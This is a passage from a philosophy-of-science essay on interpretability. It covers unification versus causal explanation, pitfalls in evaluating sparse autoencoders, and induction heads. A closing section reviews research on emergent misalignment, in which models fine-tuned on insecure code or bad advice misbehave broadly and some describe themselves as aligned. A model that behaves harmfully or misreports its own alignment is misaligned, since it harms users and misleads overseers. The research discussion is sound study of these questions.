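The spacing rule does not distinguish the causal view from Kitcher's, because both can reject the rule once an account must also cover the ablation results. To tell the views apart, we need a network whose most unifying account differs from its causally correct one, even though every statement in both is true.

Suppose a model has 30 habits that appear only on French text, such as using French quotation marks, and a separate circuit produces each one. Suppose also that one direction in its activations is active on all French text, and that ablating it changes nothing. One argument pattern then covers all 30 habits: the direction is active on this input; whenever it is active, the model shows habit B; so the model shows habit B. The causal account needs 30 patterns to reach the same conclusions.

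On the causal view, the 30 circuits explain the habits and the direction does not, even though the circuits are a less unified account. On Kitcher's view, the answer depends on which facts the patterns have to cover. If they only have to cover the outputs, the single pattern should be the better explanation, unless there is reason to reject it as too permissive. If they also have to cover the results of ablating each circuit, the 30 circuits yield more conclusions but use more patterns, and Kitcher's criteria do not show which account is better. If a unificationist insisted that the circuits are always better in such cases, the results of interventions would determine which accounts are acceptable, and unification would only rank the accounts that remain. This is close to what Strevens proposed.

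To show that unification does more than help, unificationists would need a case in which two accounts predict the same result for every possible intervention, yet one is the better explanation only because it unifies more. Induction heads that back each other up don't provide such a case. If ablating either of two heads has no effect because the other takes over, a researcher who knows the induction-head template may recognize both and ablate them together. The template helps the researcher find the cause, but the joint ablation confirms it. Non-causal explanations are better candidates, such as the geometry that makes three equal features cancel in a two-dimensional layer, because no intervention on the network can change that geometry.

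Researchers could build the French example by training a small network with 30 known circuits and one inert direction, and then check which account their methods produce.

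## Do short summaries of activations capture what the model uses?

The inert direction in the French example summarizes the activations briefly and accurately, but no later layer depends on it. This is one of four ways in which a dictionary entry can describe activations well and still miss the mechanism:

- The entry reflects a pattern in the text, which would appear even in a network that had learned nothing.
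- The entry is a by-product of how the SAE rebuilds activations, and no single feature of the network corresponds to it.
- The entry tracks a property that the activations encode but later layers do not use.
- Later layers use the property, but its effect on the output changes with the context, so the entry's label does not predict it.

An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and a low L0 in all four cases.

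### What the usual scores leave open

An SAE's copy of an activation nearly always contains some error, and the error score does not show which information is missing. Suppose the network that sorts sentences by language encodes letter patterns along one direction and the spacing before the final punctuation mark along a perpendicular one, both with strength 1. An SAE limited to one nonzero entry can keep either the letter patterns or the spacing. The squared error and L0 are both 1 in either case, but the network can sort the sentences only if the copy keeps the letter patterns.

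Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two copies with the same error and the same L0 can preserve different information. The proof needs only two inputs, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). For each input, a researcher fits a detector, a linear formula that should give 1 on that input and 0 on the other, with a penalty on large weights. If the relevant coordinate of the activation has size $x$ and the formula gives it weight $w$, the best $w$ minimizes

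$$\tfrac12(wx-1)^2+\tfrac12 w^2,$$

so $w=x/(x^2+1)$, and the detector gives $x^2/(x^2+1)$ on the input it should detect. The penalty keeps this below 1.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Detector for input 1 | Detector for input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy A | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Copy B | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Both copies use one entry per input and have a total squared error of 0.25. Copy A distorts only the detector for input 1, and copy B distorts only the other detector.

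Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra penalty for distorting such detectors. In three pairs of training runs, the penalty reduced the distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% while the reconstruction error stayed almost the same, so reconstruction error does not fully determine how much an SAE distorts these detectors.

But researchers refit these detectors for each copy, while the network's later layers stay fixed, so what researchers can read from a copy may differ from what the network uses. When Deshpande put the copies back into GPT-2, the new SAEs disturbed its predictions on ordinary text slightly less than the standard SAEs did. But they lowered accuracy 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points more on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

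### Patterns that come from the text

Much of the structure in a network's activations comes from its input. Any one text uses only a few of the many words and topics in a language, and each token enters the network as its own vector. Multiplying these vectors by a matrix, even a random one, still gives sums of a few components. An SAE might therefore find tidy entries even in an untrained network.

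Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights, though some copies kept the trained token vectors. To score an SAE, they sampled 100 entries and had a language model describe each one from texts that activate it. The language model then had to judge, from the description alone, whether marked tokens in other texts activate the entry.

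In the largest model, the random copies' scores overlapped with the trained network's, while in the smallest model the random copies scored lower. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained network with fresh noise in place of every token's vector, and its scores fell to about chance. The score therefore depends on consistent input, but in large models it hardly depends on whether the network has been trained.

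The dictionaries did differ in the range of tokens their entries responded to. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range than entries in early layers. In the random copies, most entries in every layer responded to one token or a few. An entry that responds only to "le" describes the text, but one that responds to many kinds of legal argument is more likely to reflect something the network computes. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. They cite research on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, and they suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare in the data.

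### Patterns that come from the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 entries and a target L0 of 20, matching the synthetic data.

When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of these three matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, which keeps exactly the K largest entries for each activation, found 99.9% of the true directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The best design found 43% of the directions and the others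 found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the directions found were among the most common.

This is possible because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap so much that many different sets of 20 come close to the same activation. Most of the SAEs failed even though the synthetic data matched an SAE's assumptions, just as the data of Fel and colleagues matched the assumptions of their blocks.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, while keeping part of each SAE at its random starting values. In one test, they checked whether swapping entries could make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris. The table gives the share of variance explained by one design and the editing score of another.

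| Part that stays random | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions, but each may turn by up to 37 degrees | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions, completely | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The abstract's conclusion that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs holds only for the version whose directions can turn. A 37-degree turn lets an entry reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting direction, so this version can learn a good deal. The completely frozen versions are clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, which is evidence that training finds something.

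Still, a score of about 0.6 for random directions is uncomfortably high. The editing test trains a mask to choose which of 73,728 entries to swap, and with that many to choose from, some combination may work even if no single entry means anything. Random directions also do well at classification. When Korznikov and colleagues used the single best entry to detect a concept such as positive sentiment, completely random directions were as accurate as trained ones, at 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. They conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, but they don't reject SAEs.

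### One direction that dominates the score

In many language models, a few positions in the activation have very large values on a few tokens. Early layers write these massive activations, and later attention heads attend strongly to the tokens that carry them. As a result, up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations can lie along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that this distorts both the error score and the results of ablation.

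If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{share unexplained outside the direction}}{\text{share unexplained overall}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}$$

For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance. But only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction, and the SAEs missed 33.0% of that, which accounts for all of the roughly 0.04% they left unexplained. The overall score therefore understates the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of about 890.

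The dominant direction can also make ablation results misleading. Suppose an activation is (100, 0), where the first number lies along the dominant direction. An SAE can copy it exactly with one entry pointing along (1, 0). It can also copy it exactly with two entries, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 83.3, because their second coordinates cancel. Ablating the second entry leaves (50, 66.7), which has a large value in a direction where the original had none. The network's predictions get much worse, so the entry looks important even though it corresponds to no feature in the network.

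Delisle and Tan found that this happens in practice. In GPT-2, removing a single entry could raise the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by 17%. Entries that together copy the dominant direction made up about 1% of each dictionary, but in the worst case they caused 66 times their share of the total ablation damage. Removing only the part of an important entry that lies outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. Many of these entries also don't reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. When Delisle and Tan excluded such entries from the ranking for GPT-2, the average damage from the 50 top-ranked entries fell from 0.097 to 0.013.

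Their remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the copy afterward. This reduced the error on the rest of the activation by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. They also tried using five of the most important entries to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". The switch had to follow the subject of the sentence and ignore other nouns. With standard SAEs, it never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the remedy, it worked 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, it worked about 65% of the time with or without the remedy. So massive activations account for only some of the failures.

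The problem affects some dictionaries more than others. For several published sets, the overall error score is nearly right because the developers normalized the activations first. Qwen's published dictionaries score poorly on the full set of activations but well without the roughly 0.8% that have extreme values, which Qwen also excluded in training.

### Properties that later layers do not use

An SAE trained only to copy activations also records properties the network doesn't use, such as the spacing before the final mark. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues proposed training the SAE so that the network's final output stays the same when the SAE's copy replaces the real activation. This training doesn't reward the SAE for recording properties that never affect the output. According to Deshpande, Karvonen (2025) found that training this way only briefly, at the end, gives much of the benefit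 with less computation.

An SAE trained to preserve the network's output can do so through computations that the network doesn't perform. The transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on the final output probably did this. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this problem by using only the network's own weights.

An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because the problem may be in the dictionary. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) audits SAEs for a toy network that stores 32 features in eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal matched each of the 22 with the dictionary entry closest to it in direction, presented the feature alone 500 times, and checked whether the entry ever became active. If it never did, ablating it could not change anything, so Bal called the match causally inert.

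In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were inert, compared with 2 in a good one. The count of 17 covers all the matches, although the abstract presents them as features that had passed the usual test for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Bal names only one of the 17 as above that threshold. When Bal retrained both SAEs with fixed random seeds, 18 of the poor SAE's matches passed the test, and 3 of those were inert. The good SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22. The second set of figures is the better guide, but it comes from one training run by one independent researcher.

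The two inert matches in the good SAE were inert despite having cosine similarities above 0.999. The toy network stores some features in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one entry per line, and ReLU allows that entry to be active on only one side, so ablating it does nothing to the feature on the other side. When Bal set one of these entries to a negative strength, the output for the neglected feature rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average, so the network does use the feature even though the dictionary does not detect it.

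Bal also checked 83 hand-written concepts against a published SAE for GPT-2. Only 7 passed, even after Bal lowered the threshold to 0.5. One of the 7 was inert, but 7 is too few to estimate how common that is. One entry was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests either that the entry is a poor unit or that the method for finding each concept's direction is crude.

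*Dissecting Chronos* (2026) examines a model that forecasts time series, such as sales or temperatures. Ablating any one of 392 dictionary entries made the forecasts worse, and the largest effect in the middle of the network was about 30 times the median. But moving an activation away from its computed value usually does some harm, so ablating random directions of the same size might also worsen every forecast. Without that comparison, the result does not show that the network uses the information in each entry.

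### Effects that change with the context

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, did make such a comparison. They studied three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 entries, on tasks where the answer depends on the prompt. For each task, they selected the entries that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model got right, ablated all of them together, and measured accuracy. As a control, they ablated equally many other entries that were active about as often and as strongly, and repeated this 20 times. The results for one of the SAEs were:

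| Task | Entries ablated | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy in the control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier pattern | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Give the label assigned to certain trigger words | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Apply rules about made-up words | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

Accuracy was 100% before ablation because the experiment included only examples that the model got right. Ablating the selected entries lowered accuracy more than the controls did in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though in one case the gap was under three points. This is the strongest evidence in this area that some SAE entries matter to what a network does, but it doesn't show that each entry in a group matters.

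Hoang and colleagues then ablated each entry on up to 64 texts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If an entry stands for one concept with one effect, the changes should point in the same direction every time. Among entries that help the model recall which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data to analyze. Of these, only 25 had a single consistent direction, about 19% had effects confined to a few directions, and most of the rest showed no clear pattern.

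The entries from the four prompt-based tasks were even less consistent. Of 239 entries, 3 had a single direction, 3 had effects confined to a few directions, 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of these categories. These counts depend on the thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose. They caution against applying their conclusions to the unclassified entries.

An entry whose effect changes from text to text is hard to use for steering, which means raising an entry's strength to push the output in a chosen direction. It may still be useful for explanation. An entry that helps to copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one text and "car" in another, and it would be a mistake to label it with a word when it performs an operation. The induction template likewise leaves a blank for token B and predicts that the output will change when B does. But the measurements of Hoang and colleagues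 do not distinguish an entry whose effect varies by a rule from one whose effect is erratic. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether ablating the entry lowers the score of whichever word the model should copy.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends SAEs by separating two uses. In some tasks, researchers already know the concept and want to detect it in a text or add it to a model's output. In others, they do not know which concept they are looking for.

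SAEs have done badly with known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used an SAE's entries did not beat one that used the original activations. Peng and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because the entries come from the activations and cannot contain more information. Asking the model to mention a concept steered it better than raising an SAE entry, and so did fine-tuning. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give SAE research a lower priority. However, when researchers at Anthropic raised an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, their chatbot brought the bridge into its answers, as one would expect from the entry's label.

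The case for SAEs is stronger when the concept is unknown, because an SAE produces a long list of candidates that no one had to think of beforehand. Researchers have used such lists to find which concepts predict how many readers click on a headline, which distinguish the speeches of the two parties in the US Congress, and which a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

These uses need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test a hypothesis about headlines and readers on new headlines. It does not matter whether the language model uses the concept, or even whether the entry reflects a pattern in the text that a random network would also pass on. An SAE can also supply hypotheses about how a model writes poems, but researchers have to test those by intervening on the model. Peng and colleagues make a good case for SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but this leaves open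 whether any given entry describes a mechanism.

### A decisive test

Bal ranks the available tests by how much they establish. A similar direction shows only that the entry is in the right place. Checking that the entry becomes active when the feature is present takes almost no computation and rules out entries that never respond. Ablation shows whether anything depends on the entry, and steering shows whether raising it has the intended effect. An entry can pass either ablation or steering and fail the other, as the opposite pairs in the toy network did, so neither test can replace the other.

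Passing both tests is not enough, since entries that copy the dominant direction have large ablation effects for the wrong reason. In a decisive test, researchers would write the entry's description from one set of texts, then use it to predict which outputs will change on new texts, in which direction, and which will stay the same. They would then ablate and raise the entry in many contexts and count how often the predictions hold. For an entry that copies words, the prediction would be a rule, such as "the score falls for whichever word followed the earlier pattern". An entry with varying effects could then pass if they vary as the description states.

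The count means little without controls. Ablating equally active entries chosen at random would show how much damage any ablation does. A dictionary of random directions would show how often descriptions are right by chance, and an SAE trained on a network with random weights would show which descriptions reflect only patterns in the text. Researchers should also subtract any dominant direction first, and ablate similar entries together, because one may compensate when another is removed. If descriptions from the trained SAE predicted interventions much better than descriptions from these controls, that would be good evidence that the dictionary captures what the network uses. If they did no better, short descriptions and low error would not be evidence of this.

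No experiment described here does all of this. Hoang and colleagues used matched controls but predicted only that accuracy would fall. In their editing test, Korznikov and colleagues predicted a specific change and included random dictionaries, but a trained mask chose the entries, so they did not test predictions made from any single label. Researchers could first run the full test on a small network built like the French example, where a good dictionary should produce correct predictions for the circuits and none for the direction. Success there would not show that dictionaries work on large models, though failure would count heavily against them.

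## When a broad explanation is empty

An account can cover a thousand behaviors because they share a mechanism, or only because it would have fit anything the network did. The second case is spurious unification, and Kitcher recognized in 1981 that unificationists need a way to exclude it.

The simplest case is the argument pattern "α, therefore α". Its filling instructions let any accepted statement replace α, so this one pattern yields every accepted statement. A religious version derives α from the premises "God wills that α" and "whatever God wills is so". Neither pattern explains anything, yet no rival could use fewer patterns or reach more conclusions.

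### Kitcher's reply and its limits

Kitcher's stringency requirement does not rule out patterns of the form "α, therefore α", because anyone can make such a pattern stringent by restricting α. For example, the Mendel pattern yields the expected traits of the offspring of a cross. The pattern "α, therefore α", with the instruction that α must be one of the Mendel pattern's conclusions, yields the same conclusions. It is also at least as stringent, because it allows only one argument for each conclusion and the Mendel pattern allows at least one. Replacing every pattern in science this way would produce a set that scores as well as the original, although each fact in it explains only itself.

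Kitcher noticed this too and added a test, which loosens a pattern's filling instructions until each blank accepts any expression of the same grammatical type. If the loosened pattern could yield any sentence, the original pattern's unification is spurious, because its vocabulary doesn't limit its conclusions. This excludes the religious pattern and both the loose and strict forms of "α, therefore α". The Mendel pattern passes because its conclusions are about offspring no matter what fills the blanks.

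Gijsbers argues that Kitcher's requirement excludes both too much and too little. One good explanation of why a rose is red is that John planted it and he plants only red roses. This argument has the form "α; if α then β; therefore β". If the instructions for filling in α and β are loose, that form can yield any sentence, so the requirement rejects it. Kitcher can fairly easily reply that the same argument also fits a narrower pattern that meets the requirement: "x is a rose that John planted; John plants only red roses; therefore x is red".

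If scientists can explain two facts, they can presumably explain whatever follows from them. Kitcher's theory therefore has to allow for ordinary deduction, but Gijsbers finds no good way for it to do so. Listing every valid form of inference as a separate pattern gives infinitely many patterns. Using a single pattern for all of them, "α, therefore β, where β follows from α", violates the requirement. Leaving deductions out of the count means that "α, therefore α" adds nothing to it.

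The hardest objection to answer is that the requirement excludes too little. "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" can only yield sentences about things being bigger than the moon, so it meets the requirement even though it is empty. An equally empty argument can replace the induction template. "B is more likely than it would be without H₂, therefore B is more likely than it would be without H₂" covers every case that the template covers but gives no information about attention.

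Schurz and Lambert avoid the problem by counting premises, which requires no rule about the form of arguments. Deriving a fact from itself only yields what was already a premise, so it does not count as unification. The religious pattern needs a separate premise about God's will for each fact, so deriving a thousand facts takes 1,001 premises.

### A dictionary that stores everything

Sparse dictionaries have a similar loophole. Suppose a researcher records GPT-2's activations at one layer on a million tokens and builds a dictionary with one entry for each token's activation. Every reconstruction is exact, and L0 is 1. Identifying one of a million entries takes 20 bits and encoding its strength takes 7, so each token takes about 27 bits. The public SAE with 25,000 entries takes 1,405 bits per token.

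*Interpretability as Compression* leaves the dictionary out of its count, which is reasonable for an ordinary SAE. But the dictionary of stored activations grows with every token, and each entry takes as many bits as a raw activation, 5,376. Adding the dictionary to the count, spread over the million tokens, gives these totals:

| Dictionary | Code, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
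|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw activations) | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| 25,000 entries | 1,405 | 134 | 1,539 |
| One entry per stored activation | 27 | 5,376 | 5,403 |

The stored dictionary takes slightly more bits than sending the raw activations, and more text doesn't help because each new token adds an entry. The ordinary dictionary adds only about 0.13 bits per token when its size is spread over a billion tokens. Counting the bits in the dictionary also rules out the one with an entry for every possible input, which gave the shorter description at 32-bit precision only because its entries had been left out.

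An ordinary SAE also has to be used on enough text before it shortens the description. The 25,000 entries in its dictionary take about 134 million bits and save 3,971 bits per token, so they produce a net saving only after roughly 34,000 tokens. For a single chapter of a novel, the raw numbers would be shorter.

### A lookup table made of weights

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a hypothetical decomposition of a network's weights that has the same defect. Each training input gets its own component, whose weights are chosen to give the right output on that input and which counts as important only there. A final component is the difference between the network's real weights and the sum of the others, and it counts as unimportant everywhere. The components add up to the network's weights, only one is important on each training input, and every training output is correct. But the components for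 the inputs can be constructed from the network's outputs alone, so they reveal nothing about how it computes those outputs.

A network with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, shows the problem. For three training inputs, the lookup table can split this weight into the components 2, 2, 2 and −4, which sum to 2. Each input has its own component of 2, which gives the right answer when all the others are off. If the others were unimportant on that input, leaving one of them on would do no harm. But leaving on a second 2 makes the weight 4, and the network then quadruples its input. The correct decomposition is a single component of 2 that matters on every input.

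Bushnaq and colleagues' requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination therefore excludes such a table. It also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, running both sets at once should still give the right output on both. Without this requirement, correct explanations of many single texts might not combine into an explanation of the network.

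The weaker test, which switches off everything outside the circuit, can mislead researchers. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model that gives a closing angled bracket a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". Removing certain attention subcomponents from the full model lowers this to 0.015. They then removed the same subcomponents from the circuit they had found for this prediction. Under the weaker test, the probability stayed at about 1.000, so the subcomponents looked irrelevant. When an adversary altered the parts outside the circuit instead, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

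### Empty explanations in words

Verbal explanations are harder to check because nobody specifies which parts can be filled in to fit each case. "The model can do X because it has a feature for X" can be said for any X. If the only evidence for the feature is that the model does X, then a thousand behaviors require a thousand features, just as explaining them by God's will would require a thousand acts of will. "It predicts likely text" fits every output if the only evidence that a continuation was likely is that the model produced it. *Evaluating Explanations* gives an older example, the theory that the seasons change when Zeus feels like it, which even a year without seasons would not contradict.

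Both explanations, that the network has a feature for a behavior and that it produces likely text, improve when tied to separate evidence. Researchers can find a feature's direction on one set of texts and predict what ablating it will do on another. If "likely" means frequent in the training text, the second explanation is false for some behaviors, such as repeating meaningless sequences.

### Four conditions

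These cases suggest conditions for telling a broad explanation from an empty one:

- The length of an explanation includes its patterns and whatever fills their blanks.
- Parts that the explanation treats as unused are removable in any combination.
- The explanation holds on inputs that nobody used in writing it.
- No cheap alteration leaves the explanation as good as it was.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a formula for the last condition. They score an explanation $E$ by

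$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that $E$ gives to the data and $k(E)$ is its complexity, for example its length in bits. $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. The myth of Demeter fails because deleting the goddess's name lowers $k$ and leaves the accuracy unchanged.

The formula cannot replace the other conditions. In the earlier table of a network's answers to 1,000 sentences, each answer takes one bit. Deleting an answer saves one bit of length and loses one bit of accuracy, so the score stays at −1,000. Changing an answer makes the table wrong and the score minus infinity. No small edit improves the table, so it counts as hard to vary, although the letter rule scores −400. The letter rule is not a small edit of the table, so researchers also have to compare total lengths. In addition, $\mathrm{Acc}$ measures fit to the data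 that the explanation was written for, while the paper's own discussion of the idea concerns success on new data, and a table would fail on new sentences.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a measure of how ad hoc an added hypothesis $H$ is, based on a test by the philosopher Samuel Schindler. The measure is $P(H)-P(H\mid E,B)$, where $E$ is the original explanation and $B$ is background knowledge. It is positive when $E$ and $B$ make $H$ less likely than it is by itself. Researchers have to make such additions when results don't fit a broad claim, as has happened with the following two claims.

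### Do induction heads account for most in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most of it in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Of the 34 models they studied, those with more than one layer acquired most of this ability during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the ability improved.

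The hypothesis relies on the looser version of induction, which accepts similar tokens as well as identical ones. If researchers could choose the measure of similarity after seeing the results, almost any use of context would count as induction. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31.7% of tokens in its training text complete a pair of tokens that already occurred in the same passage. Also counting pairs of similar tokens, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 between the vectors that enter the network, raises the share to 52.5%.

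The hypothesis still makes the risky prediction that a model without its induction heads should lose most of its in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The tests used few-shot prompts, which give ten examples of a task and have the model do an eleventh. The paper compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. In most of the models, adding the function-vector heads' output to a run with scrambled examples restored most of the accuracy.

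At first, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads. But heads that score high on induction tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads too, so some of the ablated heads were doing both jobs. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, models with more than a billion weights did about as well as after random ablations. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still greatly lowered accuracy. Because the comparison spares heads that do both jobs, it shows only that heads specialized in induction contribute little to these tasks.

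The result reverses on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the gain from longer text. In models with more than 345 million weights, ablating induction heads reduced this gain more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank in larger models. The dispute is therefore partly about what "in-context learning" means. A broad claim that is true under only some definitions of its terms covers less than it seems to.

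Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads, but never the reverse, so they speculated that induction is a step toward the function-vector mechanism. Şahin and colleagues tested a similar idea by discouraging copying during training. They trained one billion-weight model in the usual way and another with a loss that ignored every token that copying could predict. By the end of training, the second model was 66% less accurate than the first at repeating random sequences. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens did not have this effect. At an early checkpoint, accuracy was 93.7% with ordinary training, 93.5% with random omissions and 13.3% with the copyable tokens omitted.

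The model that was bad at copying could still learn from examples. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China.

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary model | Model discouraged from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| None with the same answer as the question | 15.1% | 22.1% |

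The second row matters because some tasks have few possible answers, so a model can do well by repeating an answer from the examples. Function-vector heads also formed in the second model and still mattered to its accuracy. The stepping-stone idea has not been ruled out, since one of that model's 128 heads still matched repeated text strongly. Both models also had low absolute accuracy, and the main comparison uses one training run for each, although a larger pair and runs with other random seeds showed similar trends.

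Even for plain copying, the evidence varies from model to model. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablations of the strongest induction head in small models. In three of them, with 125, 160 and 410 million weights, this hurt copying more than ablating random heads did. In GPT-2 models the effect was weak or undetectable. Ablating the neurons in the same layer did at least as much harm as ablating the head.

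The claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning was not empty, because it ruled out results like those of Yin and Steinhardt. It now looks false for few-shot tasks in larger models. Someone could defend it by calling function-vector heads a fuzzy kind of induction head, but it would then no longer rule out anything these experiments could find. The narrower claim that induction heads do much of a model's copying is better supported. It rules out a model that copies just as well without them, and the GPT-2 results are the main reason to doubt that it holds for every model.

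### Does a persona account for broad misbehavior?

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly on unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. This is puzzling because most of the broad misbehavior disappeared when they used the same code but presented it as material for a security course, a control described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the broad misbehavior.

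A popular explanation is that the model takes on a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from their original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* applies the idea to an incident in which its model Claude told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. On this account, insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a helpful one, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model toward such a character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites supporting evidence from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who found a "toxic persona feature" that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering this feature strengthens or weakens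 the misbehavior.

The idea that a model takes on personas from its training text can easily become an empty explanation. The text contains characters of every kind, so for any behavior there is some character who would do it. "The model did X because it took on the persona of someone who does X" therefore fits any behavior, just as "God willed it" fits any event. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues offer the idea as a "mental model", and Envisioning's glossary entry *persona selection model* notes that they leave open how completely it explains behavior. A mental model can help researchers form guesses, but they have to add something specific before a result can count against it.

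*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests a specific version, in which the character corresponds to a few directions in the activations that exist before any fine-tuning. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared a core of such directions. Ordinary fine-tuning led to broad misbehavior 27.7% of the time. Removing the core from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered this to 0.0%, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misbehavior to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also increased broad misbehavior, though it should have diluted the effect if the model learned a separate bad habit for each subject.

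This version does well on the conditions. It replaces four separate accounts with one small core, which was tested by removing it and by adding it to an untouched model. It would be false if broad misbehavior survived when the core was blocked, at least for these kinds of data. The result is only weak evidence of what the core represents, so calling it a persona needs more evidence about what else those directions do.

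*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering single features made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably produce broad misbehavior, but fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses based on the same content did.

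A defender of the persona account can reply that a document about a manipulator teaches the model about manipulators, while a manipulative answer teaches it about the Assistant. This reply fits the account well, so the measure of ad hoc additions would not penalize it much. It also makes a new, testable prediction that documents in which an AI assistant behaves badly should do more damage than otherwise similar documents about people.

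Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) present evidence that is harder to answer in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned one model on six kinds of narrow bad data, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others behaved harmfully but described themselves as aligned, which counts against the claim that fine-tuning always brings out one consistent character.

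When a model's output includes a denial that it is misaligned, the obvious reply is that a villain would lie about being one. That is plausible and not especially ad hoc. But the account then fits both admissions and denials of misalignment, so a model's self-reports are no longer evidence for or against it.

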